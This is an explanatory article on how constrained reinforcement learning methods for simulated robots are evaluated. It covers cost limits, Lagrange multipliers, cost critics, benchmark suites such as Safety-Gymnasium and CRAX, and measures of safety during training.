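# How constrained reinforcement learning methods are tested for stability, value calibration and safety

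## Constrained reinforcement learning and what an evaluation measures

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error while keeping some measure of harm below a set limit. Typical tasks are driving a robot around obstacles, walking without exceeding a speed limit, and turning left through traffic without crashing. Most published tests run in simulators.

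Constrained reinforcement learning borrows its basic vocabulary from ordinary reinforcement learning. The *agent* is the program that acts, and the *environment* is whatever it acts on. At each time step the agent observes the state of the environment, chooses an action and receives a number, the *reward*. Its *policy* is the rule that turns states into actions, now usually a neural network that outputs a probability for each possible action. An *episode* is one run from a starting state to an end, for instance 1,000 steps of a robot driving towards a series of goals. The *return* is the total reward from some point onwards, and the goal in ordinary reinforcement learning is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

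Most methods give later rewards less weight. They multiply a reward k steps ahead by γ^k, where the *discount factor* γ is between 0 and 1. In an example from Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so the agent gains by reaching the reward sooner. Discounting also keeps the sum of rewards finite in tasks that never end. As a rule of thumb, the agent looks about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is 100 steps at γ = 0.99.

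A designer who wants the robot to avoid collisions could subtract a penalty from the reward for each one, but would have to guess the right penalty. If it is too small, the robot drives through the obstacles, and if it is too large, the robot learns to stand still. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani et al., 2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, gives the burden of choosing this penalty as the reason for writing safety as an explicit constraint instead.

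The standard way to write it is the *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP. The environment now sends back two numbers at every step, a reward r and a cost c, where the cost is zero or positive and often just 1 for a dangerous step and 0 for any other. The problem is

$$\max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d,$$

where π is the policy, J_r its expected return, J_c its expected total cost and d the cost limit. A policy that meets the limit is *feasible*. The constraint bounds an average, which is weaker than it may sound. A policy that costs nothing in nine episodes out of ten and 200 units in the tenth has an expected cost of 20, and with a limit of 25 it is feasible.

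Researchers also differ on which average they bound. Lim and Yoo (2026), in *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism*, use the expected discounted cost of a whole run. Wu, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Primal-Dual Safe Reinforcement Learning*, average the discounted future cost over all the states that the policy visits. Tomilin and colleagues set a much stronger constraint, which must hold for every state separately, but their experiments use a simpler test. They run the final policy for 128 episodes, add up each episode's cost without discounting, and call the policy safe if the average is below 25. So the constraint in a paper's problem statement and the cost in its results may well be different quantities.

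### Critics, and how the actor uses them

Judging an action by waiting until the episode ends is slow and noisy, so many methods learn a *critic*. A critic takes a state, or a state and an action, and predicts the discounted total of future reward or cost under the current policy. Constrained methods commonly learn a *reward critic*, Q_r, and a separate *cost critic*, Q_c.

A critic learns from single steps. Suppose the robot takes an action, incurs a cost of 1, and lands in a state from which the cost critic predicts a further 2.0. With γ = 0.99, the target for the earlier prediction is 1 + 0.99 × 2.0 = 2.98. If the critic had predicted 2.5, training raises that prediction slightly. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Cen and colleagues, 2022) describes a common method, which stores past steps in a *replay buffer*, draws batches from it, and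 reduces the squared gap between prediction and target. A slowly updated copy of the critic supplies the targets. Because part of each target is itself a prediction (1.98 of the 2.98 here), an error in one state's prediction spreads to the predictions for the states before it.

In an *actor-critic* method, the actor is the policy. Training alternates between improving the critics on recent experience and shifting the policy towards actions with better critic estimates. With one critic for reward and one for cost, the actor needs a weight λ on cost, and it favours actions with a high Q_r − λQ_c. Suppose action A has an estimated reward of 10 and an estimated cost of 4, and action B has a reward of 8 and a cost of 1. At λ = 0.5 the scores are 8 and 7.5, so the actor favours A. At λ = 1 they are 6 and 7, so it favours B.

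Some earlier methods trained a single critic on reward and weighted cost combined. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel, 2020) uses separate critics for reward and cost because λ, the weight on cost, may change quickly during training, and a combined critic is out of date whenever λ changes.

### The Lagrange multiplier

The exchange rate λ is the *Lagrange multiplier*, and the point of the method is that nobody has to guess it. The constrained problem becomes

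$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\; \max_{\pi}\; J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\bigl(J_c(\pi) - d\bigr).$$

For a policy over the limit the bracket is positive, and a larger λ can drag the objective down as far as one likes, so an infeasible policy cannot win. For a policy under the limit the minimum is at λ = 0, where the penalty vanishes and only the return counts. Practical methods never carry the minimization to its end. They alternate small steps, improving the policy a little at the current λ and then adjusting λ:

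$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\bigl(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(C - d)\bigr).$$

Here C is the measured or estimated cost of the current policy, d is the limit on C, and η is a step size that sets how fast λ changes. The maximum with zero keeps λ from turning negative, since a negative λ would reward the agent for doing harm. With λ = 0.50, η = 0.01 and d = 25, a cost of 40 raises λ to 0.65 and a cost of 15 lowers it to 0.40. Because λ adds up past violations, it reacts late, which can make the cost swing back and forth across the limit.

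The size of λ means little on its own. As Stooke and colleagues point out, multiplying all the rewards in a task by ten does not change the best policy but requires a λ ten times as large.

A uniform error matters more in the cost critic than in the reward critic. If the reward critic is 3 too high for every action, the actor still picks the same actions, because only their order matters. A cost critic that is 1 too low for every action doesn't change the actor's choices either, as long as the multiplier λ is fixed. But the update for λ compares the estimated cost with a fixed limit. If the true cost is slightly above the limit and the estimate is slightly below it, λ falls when it should rise, and the actor then trains with the wrong weighting of cost against reward. Wu and colleagues therefore argue that cost estimates have to be accurate in absolute terms, while reward estimates only need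 to rank actions correctly. The argument applies to any method that uses a critic's output to update λ. Stooke and colleagues avoided the problem in the λ update by using the episodic costs observed during training, though other methods cannot always do this, depending on where their data come from.

### On-policy and off-policy learning

*On-policy* methods learn only from data that the current policy produced, so after each update they throw the data away and collect more. *Off-policy* methods can learn from the actions of any policy, including older versions of the agent or a human demonstrator. They therefore need far fewer steps in the environment, which is a serious advantage when every step risks a collision.

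The choice between on-policy and off-policy learning changes what a training cost curve shows. An on-policy method collects data with the policy it is training, so *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) treats training cost and test cost as identical for its on-policy baselines. An off-policy method may explore with one policy and deploy another, and its replay buffer also holds data from earlier policies. The deployed policy can therefore stay under the cost limit even if data collection exceeds it. Cost critics also tend to underestimate costs in this setting, partly because training the actor favours actions whose costs are underestimated.

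Even an on-policy cost estimate can mix data from several policies. Lim and Yoo study training that runs very many simulated environments at once and updates the policy after a short stretch in each. If an episode lasts 1,000 steps and the policy changes every 20 steps, 50 successive policies contribute to that episode's cost. To avoid this, they start the environments at different points of the episode, so that one batch of short stretches covers its whole length, and estimate the episode's cost from that batch.

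### Episodic cost and discounted cost

A critic predicts a discounted sum of costs, but benchmarks mostly set the limit on the *episodic cost*, the undiscounted sum over one episode. The two are on very different scales.

Suppose a 1,000-step episode has an episodic cost of 25, spread evenly at 0.025 per step. With γ = 0.99, the discounted cost from the first step is 0.025 × (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + …). The sum in brackets is almost exactly 100, so the discounted cost is about 2.5. A perfect critic would therefore output about 2.5 for a policy exactly at a limit of 25. Comparing that output directly with 25 would push λ towards zero and keep it there until the robot incurred about 250 units of cost per episode.

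Off-policy methods that feed the critic's output into the multiplier have to convert the limit. Liu and colleagues give the formula that Li and colleagues later used for all their off-policy methods:

$$d_{\text{discounted}} = d_{\text{episode}} \times \frac{1-\gamma^{T}}{T\,(1-\gamma)},$$

where T is the length of the episode. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (2021) reaches the same place from a tolerated rate of dangerous actions: a rate of 0.1 per step at γ = 0.99 becomes a discounted limit of 0.1/0.01 = 10.

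The factor for converting an episodic limit to a discounted one depends on the task. Li and colleagues' navigation tasks have 400 steps and γ = 0.975, so their episodic limit of 10 converts to 1.0, a ratio of ten to one. Their driving tasks have 240 steps, and the limit of 0.01 converts to about 0.0017, a ratio of six to one. For their speed-limited walking robots, the main text gives the episodic limit as 5 and the appendix gives 25, which convert to 0.5 and 2.5. Anyone comparing against those results needs to know which limit was used.

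The formula assumes that cost is equally likely at every step, which is often false. If all 25 units fall in the first 25 steps, one per step, the discounted cost from the start is about 22. If they fall in the last 25 steps, it is about 0.001, although the episodic cost is still 25. Averaging over all the states visited in the episode, as Wu and colleagues' constraint does, narrows the range to about 0.3 for the early case and 2.5 for the late one, but this makes the early case look far safer than it is. So even a cost critic with no error can steer a policy to the wrong episodic cost if the cost is concentrated in one part of the episode.

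### Four questions

Someone evaluating a constrained method wants to know four things:

1. How good and how safe is the final policy?
2. How much harm did the agent do while learning?
3. How steady was training?
4. Were the learned values right?

The answers can conflict within a single run. In an invented example, an off-policy method trains with a limit of 25, episodes of 1,000 steps and γ = 0.99. Training lasts ten *epochs* (fixed blocks of training) of 20 episodes each, and the average episodic cost in each epoch is 60, 80, 55, 20, 10, 35, 15, 30, 20 and 28.

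After training, the researchers switch exploration off and run the learned policy for 100 episodes. It earns a return of 18 with an average cost of 22. An agent that ignored cost would earn a return of 24. By the first question, the policy succeeds because it is feasible and keeps three quarters of that return.

During training, however, the average cost was 35.3 per episode, 41% over the limit. The total over 200 episodes was 7,060, compared with 5,000 for a run held exactly at the limit. This excess hardly matters in a simulator, but on a real robot the first three epochs might have ended the project.

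Training had not settled either. Three of the last five epochs were over the limit, and the final result could easily have been worse if the researchers had stopped at a different epoch.

The critic also underestimated the cost. For the final policy, it predicts a discounted cost of 1.4 from the start of an episode, but the test episodes give 2.2. Both are below the converted limit of 2.5, so the error does not change the direction in which the multiplier λ moves. Two epochs earlier, the critic predicted 2.1 when the true value was 3.0, so λ decreased when it should have increased. The acceptable test result was partly luck, which cannot be detected from the return or the test cost.

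The first question has to include return as well as cost because a robot that never moves would do well on the last three questions. It would cause no harm, its cost curve would be flat, and its cost critic would correctly predict zero.

Li and colleagues trained several methods to overtake a slow vehicle in a driving simulator, then tested each on 2,000 episodes. Their version of ORAC, a method that deliberately explores promising but uncertain actions, had 97 test collisions, the fewest of any method. CAL, the method of Wu and colleagues, had 186. During training, however, ORAC had 3,215 unsafe events and CAL had 1,544. ORAC also ran out of time before reaching the goal in 887 test episodes, compared with one for CAL, so part of its low collision count may come from not overtaking. Li and colleagues' own method, COX-Q, had 99 test collisions, no timeouts and 1,665 unsafe events in training.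 They trained each method only once on these tasks, with the same random seed, so the difference between 97 and 99 collisions is too small to rank ORAC above COX-Q, and even the larger gaps could change in a second run.

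## The benchmark tasks and the baseline methods

Most comparisons of constrained methods use simulated robot tasks derived from Safety Gym, which Ray, Achiam and Amodei released at OpenAI in 2019. Safety Gym has three robots. Point turns and moves forwards or backwards on a flat floor, Car steers by driving its two wheels separately, and Doggo walks on four legs. Each robot can travel to a series of goals, push a box to them or press a series of buttons, and it incurs a cost when it runs into something on the way.

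Safety Gym accessed the MuJoCo physics simulator through an interface that was no longer supported after 2021. *Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt the tasks directly on MuJoCo. It also added a racing car, a four-legged robot called Ant, tasks with a speed limit, camera-only tasks and tasks for several agents, along with a library of 16 algorithms. It is now the most widely used suite for constrained robot control.

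*GUARD* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2023) covers a wide variety of problems, with seven tasks, eight kinds of constraint, and robots that Safety Gym lacks, such as drones and arms. (The paper gives the number of robots as 11 in its introduction but eight in its description of the test suite.) GUARD also compares safety mechanisms more cleanly than most, because all its algorithms build on *trust region policy optimization* (TRPO), which keeps each new policy close to the previous one, and use the same networks and training procedure. A gap between two methods in GUARD is therefore more likely to come from how they handle the constraint than from a better underlying learner.

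Other suites are narrower. MetaDrive generates varied road scenarios for driving agents. HASARD uses the engine of a first-person shooter to test agents that learn from images. Safe-Control-Gym has simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a cart or flying a quadrotor, and researchers can add disturbances to them. DSRL supplies recorded episodes for offline learning, where the agent trains on a fixed dataset without interacting with the environment.

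### Navigation and velocity tasks

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (Li, Ruan and Geng, 2026) describes the agent's observations, rewards and costs in Safety-Gymnasium. In the Goal task with the Point robot, the agent receives 60 numbers at each step. Twelve come from the robot's accelerometer, velocity sensor, gyroscope and magnetometer, and the other 48 are lidar readings of nearby objects. Push and Button have more kinds of object, so the agent receives 76 numbers. Its action consists of two numbers, one for turning and one for moving forwards or backwards.

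At each step, the robot earns a reward equal to how much closer it has moved to its target, plus a bonus if it reaches the target. Moving away earns an equivalent negative reward, so driving back and forth gains nothing. In Push, the robot earns rewards for approaching the box and for moving the box closer to the goal. A new target appears after each success, and each episode runs for 1,000 steps.

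The cost is 1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. What counts as a collision depends on the task:

- In Goal, the robot must avoid hazards, which are circular areas on the floor, and vases, which are fragile objects that it must not touch or move.
- In Push, it must avoid hazards and pillars.
- In Button, it must avoid hazards, the wrong buttons and *gremlins*, which are moving objects.

The robot can move through hazards, and the shortest route to the goal often crosses one. This causes most of the conflict between reward and cost.

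The Circle task has a conflict that is easier to write down. The robot earns reward for moving fast around a circle of radius R, but walls at x = ±x_lim cut off the sides of the circle:

$$r = \frac{x\,v_y - y\,v_x}{1+\left|\sqrt{x^2+y^2}-R\right|}, \qquad c = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |x|>x_{\text{lim}}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With a circle of radius R = 1.5 and walls at x = ±1, a robot that follows the circle at speed 1 earns 1.5 per step. At (1, 0), where it has to run along the wall instead, the same speed earns 1/1.5, or about 0.67. The best safe path follows the circle where it lies between the walls and follows the walls elsewhere.

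In the velocity tasks, a legged robot earns reward for moving forwards, minus a penalty for large actions. It observes the positions and velocities of its own joints, given as 12 numbers for the two-legged Walker2d and 350 for the Humanoid. The cost is 1 at every step where the robot's speed exceeds a threshold by any amount, so a cost limit of 25 allows 25 such steps per episode.

Velocity tasks are easier than navigation tasks. They contain no random obstacles, and every constrained method that Ji and colleagues ran met the limit of 25 when averaged over the six velocity tasks. Results varied far more in navigation, where the layout changes from episode to episode.

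### CRAX

Tomilin and colleagues built CRAX to run entirely on a graphics processor. Four of its eight tasks (Goal, Circle, Push and Velocity) are based on Safety-Gymnasium, and the other four are new. Most tasks support several robots, but the main experiments use one robot per task.

| Task and robot | Earns reward for | Incurs cost for | Levels 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (Point) | approaching and reaching goals | entering hazards or hitting solid obstacles | 12, 16 and 20 hazards and obstacles |
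| Circle (Point) | speed around a circle | leaving the boundary or entering hazards | tighter boundary; 0, 1 and 2 hazards |
| Push (Point) | bringing a block to a goal | touching hazards | goal speed 0, 0.3 and 0.6 |
| Velocity (Humanoid) | moving forwards | exceeding the speed limit | 1.41, 1.06 and 0.71 m/s |
| Height (Humanoid) | moving forwards | rising above a low ceiling | 1.30, 1.15 and 1.00 m |
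| Lift (Spider, six legs) | moving forwards | putting a restricted foot down | 2, 3 and 4 restricted feet |
| Pathway (Walker2d) | moving forwards and staying upright | stepping on hazards or falling | gaps of up to 6, 4 and 2 m |
| Reach (two-link arm) | getting close to a target | any part of the arm crossing a hazard | 4, 7 and 10 hazards |

The costs come from five types of constraint. Violating a velocity, contact or boundary constraint incurs a fixed cost at each step. Violating a height constraint incurs a cost that grows as the robot rises above the threshold. For hazard constraints, hitting a solid obstacle has a fixed cost, while the cost of entering a hazard area usually grows with depth. In Pathway it grows with the square of the depth, so a foot halfway between the edge of a hazard and its centre incurs a quarter of the cost of a foot at the centre. The same total cost can therefore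 reflect different behaviour in different tasks. For example, a total of 25 can come from 25 steps of speeding in Velocity or from a great many shallow entries into hazards in Pathway.

By default, the agent receives its body state and, for navigation, lidar and compass readings. It can also learn from 64 × 64 pixel camera images. The methods learned something useful from images only in Goal, Push and Circle. In the other five tasks, even an agent that ignored cost failed, so the image-based results for those tasks don't measure safety.

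The main attraction of CRAX is its speed. Tomilin and colleagues compared it with Safety-Gymnasium on identical hardware, using three tasks that both include. Safety-Gymnasium is faster with a few parallel copies of the environment, but it levels off at 3,000 to 20,000 steps per second, and it ran out of memory beyond 256 copies. CRAX keeps getting faster up to thousands of copies. It peaks at about 340,000 steps per second on Humanoid Velocity and around a million on the other two tasks, which is 25 to 180 times the peak of Safety-Gymnasium. Simulating the 500 million steps of one CRAX training run takes a little over eight minutes at a million steps per second, compared with about seven hours at 20,000. Tomilin and colleagues estimate that their whole evaluation takes two weeks on one H100 processor and would take close to a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

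These are counts of simulated steps, so they would mean little if the agents learned something different in the faster simulator. To check this, Tomilin and colleagues trained a constrained method on the Ant velocity task in both suites, with the same limit and ten runs in each. Both versions reached a return of about 3,000 with a cost around 25, though this took about 1.0 million steps in CRAX and 1.9 million in Safety-Gymnasium. The result is reassuring, but it covers only one task. Goal and Push are deliberately harder in CRAX, with denser and more varied hazards, so their scores are not comparable across the two suites.

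### How the baselines handle the constraint

Most of the standard baselines start from *proximal policy optimization* (PPO), an on-policy actor-critic method. After each batch of experience, PPO shifts the policy towards actions that did better than expected, and it clips the change so that no single update moves the policy too far. Plain PPO doesn't take cost into account. The simplest way to include it is to subtract the cost from the reward with a fixed weight, which is 1 in CRAX, and train as usual. Tomilin and colleagues call this PPOCost.

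*PPO-Lagrangian* replaces the fixed weight with the Lagrange multiplier λ. Its *PID variant* (proportional, integral and derivative) reacts sooner because λ also responds directly to the size of the current violation and to how fast the cost is rising.

*Constrained policy optimization* (CPO) has no running multiplier. It extends TRPO: each update looks for the largest gain in reward among policies that are close to the current one and that also satisfy

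$$J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\left[A_c\right] \le d.$$

Here J_c(π_k) is the discounted cost of the current policy, and A_c is the *cost advantage* of an action, or how much more future cost it brings than the current policy's average action in the same state. The expectation is over states that the current policy visits and actions that the new policy takes. Suppose the current cost is 2.3, the limit is 2.5 and γ = 0.99. The factor 1/(1 − γ) is 100, so the average cost advantage of the new policy may be at most 0.002. A small error in the estimated advantages could push the new policy over the limit. In theory, CPO bounds the size of a violation, but in practice it solves an approximation of this problem, which Ji and colleagues note sometimes leads to bad updates.

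*FOCOPS* (first order constrained optimization in policy space) addresses much the same problem in two stages. It first finds the best nearby policy, whether or not the network can represent it, and then moves the network towards that policy. This avoids the compute-heavy second-order calculations in CPO.

*P3O* (penalized PPO) adds a term to PPO's objective that penalizes exceeding the cost limit. In CRAX, the penalty coefficient starts at 0.01, and at each update it grows by 10% if the policy violates the constraint and shrinks by 10% otherwise. *CRPO* takes a step to improve reward if the estimated cost is within the limit and a step to reduce cost if it is not.

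*Sauté* changes the task instead of the update by adding the remaining safety budget to what the agent observes and penalizing the agent once the budget has run out. The agent can therefore become more careful as its budget shrinks. Sauté is meant to keep nearly every episode within the budget, which is stricter than keeping the average within it. A benchmark that reports only average cost doesn't show whether Sauté meets this stricter goal.

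A baseline's performance depends on its implementation as well as its algorithm, so a new method can look strong or weak depending on which implementation it is compared with. Ji and colleagues compared their implementations with older ones at a cost limit of 25. On the Humanoid velocity task, their PPO-Lagrangian earned 72% of unconstrained PPO's reward, while OpenAI's earlier code earned 7%, and both stayed within the limit. On Car Button, their FOCOPS earned 4% of PPO's reward at 1.2 times the cost limit, while the original code earned 53% at six times the limit.

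### What the two simplest baselines reveal

Unconstrained PPO is trained only to maximize reward, so its cost shows how dangerous a task is when an agent ignores safety. On the Ant velocity task in Safety-Gymnasium, it has a cost of 944 in a 1,000-step episode, which means it exceeds the speed limit almost all the time. Comparing a constrained method with it also gives a rough measure of how much reward is lost by making the agent safer. Across the velocity tasks, Ji and colleagues found that PPO-Lagrangian cut the cost by 98% and lost 45% of the reward.

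Constrained methods can earn more reward than unconstrained PPO, although many tables implicitly treat PPO's reward as a ceiling by dividing every reward by it. A constraint can only shrink the set of allowed policies, so the best constrained policy can't earn more than the best unconstrained one, but PPO doesn't always find the best unconstrained policy. On Level 2 of Point Goal in CRAX, PPO earns a reward of 30.0 with a cost of 97, while FOCOPS earns 73.3 with a cost of 24.6. On that task, PPO is a poor guide to how much reward is lost by satisfying the constraint, and a normalized score above 1 mostly reflects how badly PPO learned.

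The penalty baseline tests whether the task needs an adaptive constraint method at all. On Level 1 of Point Circle, PPOCost uses a fixed penalty weight that was not tuned for this task, and it earns a reward of 103.8 with a cost of 11.9. PPO-Lagrangian earns less reward with a higher cost (89.9 and 25.3), as does the PID variant (90.5 and 21.8).

The same penalty weight does badly on other tasks. On Level 1 of Point Push, PPOCost has a cost of 150.8, six times the limit. On Humanoid Velocity its cost is only 1.0, so it leaves nearly all of the allowed cost unused, and it gets less reward than PPO-Lagrangian (2,221 against 2,443). On Spider Lift its cost rises from 23.0 at Level 1 to 56.7 and then 115.8, because the penalty stays the same as the task gets harder. These results are a reasonably good argument for adaptive methods, but a penalty tuned separately for each task would be a fairer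 baseline, since an engineer without a constrained method would try that.

### How the cost limit shapes the test

A cost limit tests safety only if an agent that ignores the limit would exceed it. On Level 1 of Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway, unconstrained PPO ends with costs of 20.2 and 15.0, both under the limit of 25. PPO therefore counts as safe on two of the eight Level 1 tasks, and a constrained method could pass the same two even if its constraint had no effect. Walker Pathway has the same problem at Level 2, where PPO's cost is 21.8.

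Whether a cost limit binds also depends on the learner, because a task can look harmless if the unconstrained baseline never learned to do anything dangerous in it. Tomilin and colleagues ran soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method that also ignores cost, on Level 1 of Humanoid Height, and its cost did exceed the limit of 25.

The Height results show that a method can lose a lot of reward to a constraint it would have satisfied anyway. If the limit doesn't bind, λ should stay at zero and PPO-Lagrangian should behave like PPO, but it earns a reward of 2,793 with a cost of 6.4, while PPO earns 5,230. This may be because CRAX updates λ by comparing cost per step with the episode limit divided by the full episode length, which gives 0.025 per step here. An agent that falls after 100 steps with a cost of 5 is far below the episode limit of 25, but its cost of 0.05 per step is twice the per-step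 limit, so λ would rise.

Limits can also be too tight to be informative. Li, Ruan and Geng studied agents that learn the safety constraint from comparisons between pairs of episodes, and set a separate limit for each task: 5 for the velocity tasks, 20 for Goal, 35 for Push and 40 for Button. They then repeated the experiments with a limit of 20 for every task. The return of PPO-Lagrangian, which had access to the true costs, fell from 4.77 to 1.81 on Push and from 8.96 to 2.62 on Button. The other methods had returns between −2.7 and 2.0 on these two tasks under the uniform limit. Li, Ruan and Geng conclude that this limit makes the methods indistinguishable. Their conclusion is about right for return but overstated for safety, because PPO-Lagrangian stayed within the limit on both tasks while one of the other methods exceeded it, with costs of 28.2 on Push and 25.7 on Button.

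The same change had little effect on the velocity tasks, although it made their limit four times looser. PPO-Lagrangian's return rose by 7% on HalfCheetah, 6% on Humanoid and less than 1% on Walker2d, probably because a robot can run just below the speed threshold at no cost, and 15 more steps of speeding add little return over a whole episode.

Near-zero returns don't prove that a limit is impossible to meet. In OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms*, a page of benchmark results from another code library, PPO earns 17.5 on the first constrained level of Car Button with a cost of 374. With a limit of 25, PPO-Lagrangian, its PID variant, CPO, FOCOPS, P3O and Sauté all earn between −2.1 and 0.8, and only the PID variant meets the limit. Yet a version of PPO that ends the episode when the budget runs out earns 4.5 with a cost of exactly 25. Some reward was available within the budget, and the standard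 methods failed to find it. (Ending the episode is easy in a simulator. A real car would need a safe way to stop.)

The same cost limit also requires very different amounts of caution in different tasks. On the first constrained level of the Point tasks in Safety-Gymnasium, Ji and colleagues measured costs of 48 for PPO in Goal and 151 in Button. A limit of 25 therefore requires cutting the cost by roughly half in Goal and five sixths in Button. The change in reward is also not proportional to the change in the limit. When Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with limits of 15, 25 and 35, lowering the limit from 25 to 15 reduced the reward much more than raising it from 25 to 35 increased it.

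How strict a cost limit is also depends on episode length. CRAX uses a limit of 25 for every task, but its episodes last 200 steps in Reach, 500 in Lift and 1,000 or 2,000 in the rest. If each unsafe step costs 1, the agent may be unsafe for 12.5% of an episode in Reach but only 1.25% in Velocity. The limit of 10 that Li, Kooij and Spaan used for their 400-step navigation tasks allows 2.5%, the same as Safety-Gymnasium's usual 25 over 1,000 steps.

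Papers use cost limits of 5, 10, 20 and 25 on related tasks, so their results cannot be compared in one table, even after rescaling by the limit. Ji and colleagues report a return of 12.5 and a cost of 37.6 for PPO-Lagrangian on the first constrained level of Point Goal, with a limit of 25. Li, Ruan and Geng report a return of 23.5 and a cost of 20.7 for PPO-Lagrangian on their Point Goal task, with a limit of 20. The return is nearly twice as high under the stricter limit, although a stricter limit should lower it. The two studies also differ in code, network sizes and possibly task level, and together these differences outweigh the effect of the limit.

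## How safety during learning is measured

Benchmarks usually test the policy produced at the end of training, which no longer makes most of the early mistakes. Its test cost can be the same whether the agent crashed ten times during training or ten thousand times. PPO-Lagrangian, its PID variant and P3O finish Level 1 of Humanoid Velocity in CRAX with average costs of 12.0, 14.3 and 19.3, all within the limit of 25. Tomilin and colleagues also examined the training curves of these runs and found that all three methods had exceeded the limit earlier. Averaged over the whole of training, P3O exceeded it by more than 25 units per episode.

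When part of the learning happens on a real robot or in real traffic, researchers have to decide how to count this harm.

### Counts and frequencies

The simplest measure is the total number of unsafe events during training, or the total cost. Dividing the total cost by the number of steps gives the *cost rate*. If each unsafe step costs 1, a cost rate of 0.05 means that the agent was unsafe on 5% of steps.

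The total number of safety violations depends heavily on how many chances the agent had to commit them. *CAPSULE* (2026), which tests a method that adjusts an agent's actions to keep it safe, reports a large rise in violations for all algorithms on the HalfCheetah robot, because an episode continues after the robot topples or breaks the speed limit and violations keep adding up. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, accounts for the number of chances by dividing violations by the number of situations in which one could have occurred. The total is still the right measure of the harm done, but it can be misleading about reliability. A robot that fails in 5 of 10 risky situations has a lower total than one that fails in 50 of 1,000, although it is less reliable.

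Another option is to count unsafe episodes. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) reports the share of training episodes whose cost exceeds the limit and the average excess among those episodes. The average excess can rise even when a method becomes safer. Suppose nine episodes exceed the limit by 5 and one exceeds it by 50, for an average excess of 9.5. A better method that prevents the nine smaller violations has an average excess of 50. Multiplying the share by the average excess avoids this problem because it gives the average over all episodes, with safe episodes counted as zero.

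Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026), in *CSPO*, instead use *violation frequency*, the fraction of training epochs within a stated window whose average episodic cost is above the limit. The result depends on the window. In the invented ten-epoch run from the first section, six epochs were over the limit, giving a violation frequency of 0.6 for the whole run. Belouadah and colleagues start counting after 30% of training, which in this example would exclude the three worst epochs and leave three violations in seven epochs, or 0.43.

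Measuring violations over a late window of training is a reasonable way to see whether a method settles down and how fast it recovers from a violation. It is a poor way to measure harm, since early training is often the most dangerous part. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tracks the violation rate over a moving window in an environment that keeps changing. The rate rises in short bursts when the agent encounters unfamiliar conditions, and the methods differ most early in training.

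Violation frequency also ignores the size of a violation. With a cost limit of 25, a run whose cost alternates between 24 and 26 has a frequency of 0.5, as does a run that alternates between 0 and 500. This particularly disadvantages Lagrangian methods, because they push the cost towards the limit, where it then fluctuates just above and below.

### Cumulative violation and reward efficiency

Tomilin and colleagues combine the size and duration of violations in one number. If Ĉ(t) is the average episodic cost after t steps, and training runs from T₀ to T₁, the *cumulative violation* is

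$$\text{CumViol} = \frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\max\bigl(\hat{C}(t)-d,\;0\bigr)\,dt.$$

The integral adds up the amount by which the cost exceeds the limit d, and periods when the cost is below the limit add zero. Dividing the integral by the length of training gives the average excess, and dividing that by d expresses it as a fraction of the limit.

Here are three invented runs with a limit of 25, each divided into four equal intervals:

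| Cost in each interval | Average cost | Peak | Intervals over the limit | Cumulative violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75, 25, 25, 25 | 37.5 | 75 | 1 of 4 | 0.5 |
| 35, 40, 40, 35 | 37.5 | 40 | 4 of 4 | 0.5 |
| 75, 0, 0, 25 | 25 | 75 | 1 of 4 | 0.5 |

The first run exceeds the limit by 50 in one interval, and the second exceeds it by 10, 15, 15 and 10 in four. The average excess is 12.5 in both runs, half the limit. An engineer who can watch the robot closely for the first quarter of training would probably prefer the first run, and one who can't tolerate a cost of 75 even briefly would prefer the second. Belouadah and colleagues count violations only after 30% of training, which would give the first run a violation frequency of 0 and the second a frequency of 1.

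The third run has an average cost exactly at the limit, but its cumulative violation is still 0.5 because safe periods don't offset unsafe ones in this measure. That seems right if the cost represents broken equipment or injuries.

Cumulative violation is an average, despite its name, so it doesn't grow with the length of training. A value of 0.5 at a limit of 25 means an average excess of 12.5 units per episode. At that rate, a CRAX run of 500 million steps, with 1,000-step episodes, would accumulate 6.25 million units of excess. A method with the same score that needs only a million steps would accumulate 12,500. The score doesn't reflect this advantage of sample-efficient methods unless it is multiplied by the length of training.

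To show what a method gains in return for its violations, Tomilin and colleagues also measure how early it earns reward. Their *reward efficiency* is

$$\text{RewEff} = \frac{1}{R^{*}\,(T_1-T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1}\hat{R}(t)\,dt,$$

where R̂(t) is the average episodic return after t steps and R* is the best final return of any constrained method on that task. Suppose R* is 100. A method that earns nothing for the first tenth of training and 80 from then on scores 0.72. A method that climbs steadily from 0 to 90 scores 0.45, although it ends with a higher return. The score is relative to the methods in the comparison, so adding a stronger method would lower everyone else's.

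Tomilin and colleagues calculated both measures for four methods on the Level 1 tasks, with ten runs each. P3O had the highest average reward efficiency, at 0.59, compared with 0.51 for PPO-Lagrangian and 0.48 for the PID variant. It also had the largest cumulative violation, or tied for the largest, on every task except Point Circle. The ties were on Humanoid Height and Walker Pathway, where no method ever exceeded the limit. P3O's low initial penalty coefficient may well explain both its speed and its violations. The coefficient needs nearly 50 increases to reach 1, and until then the agent is close to unconstrained.

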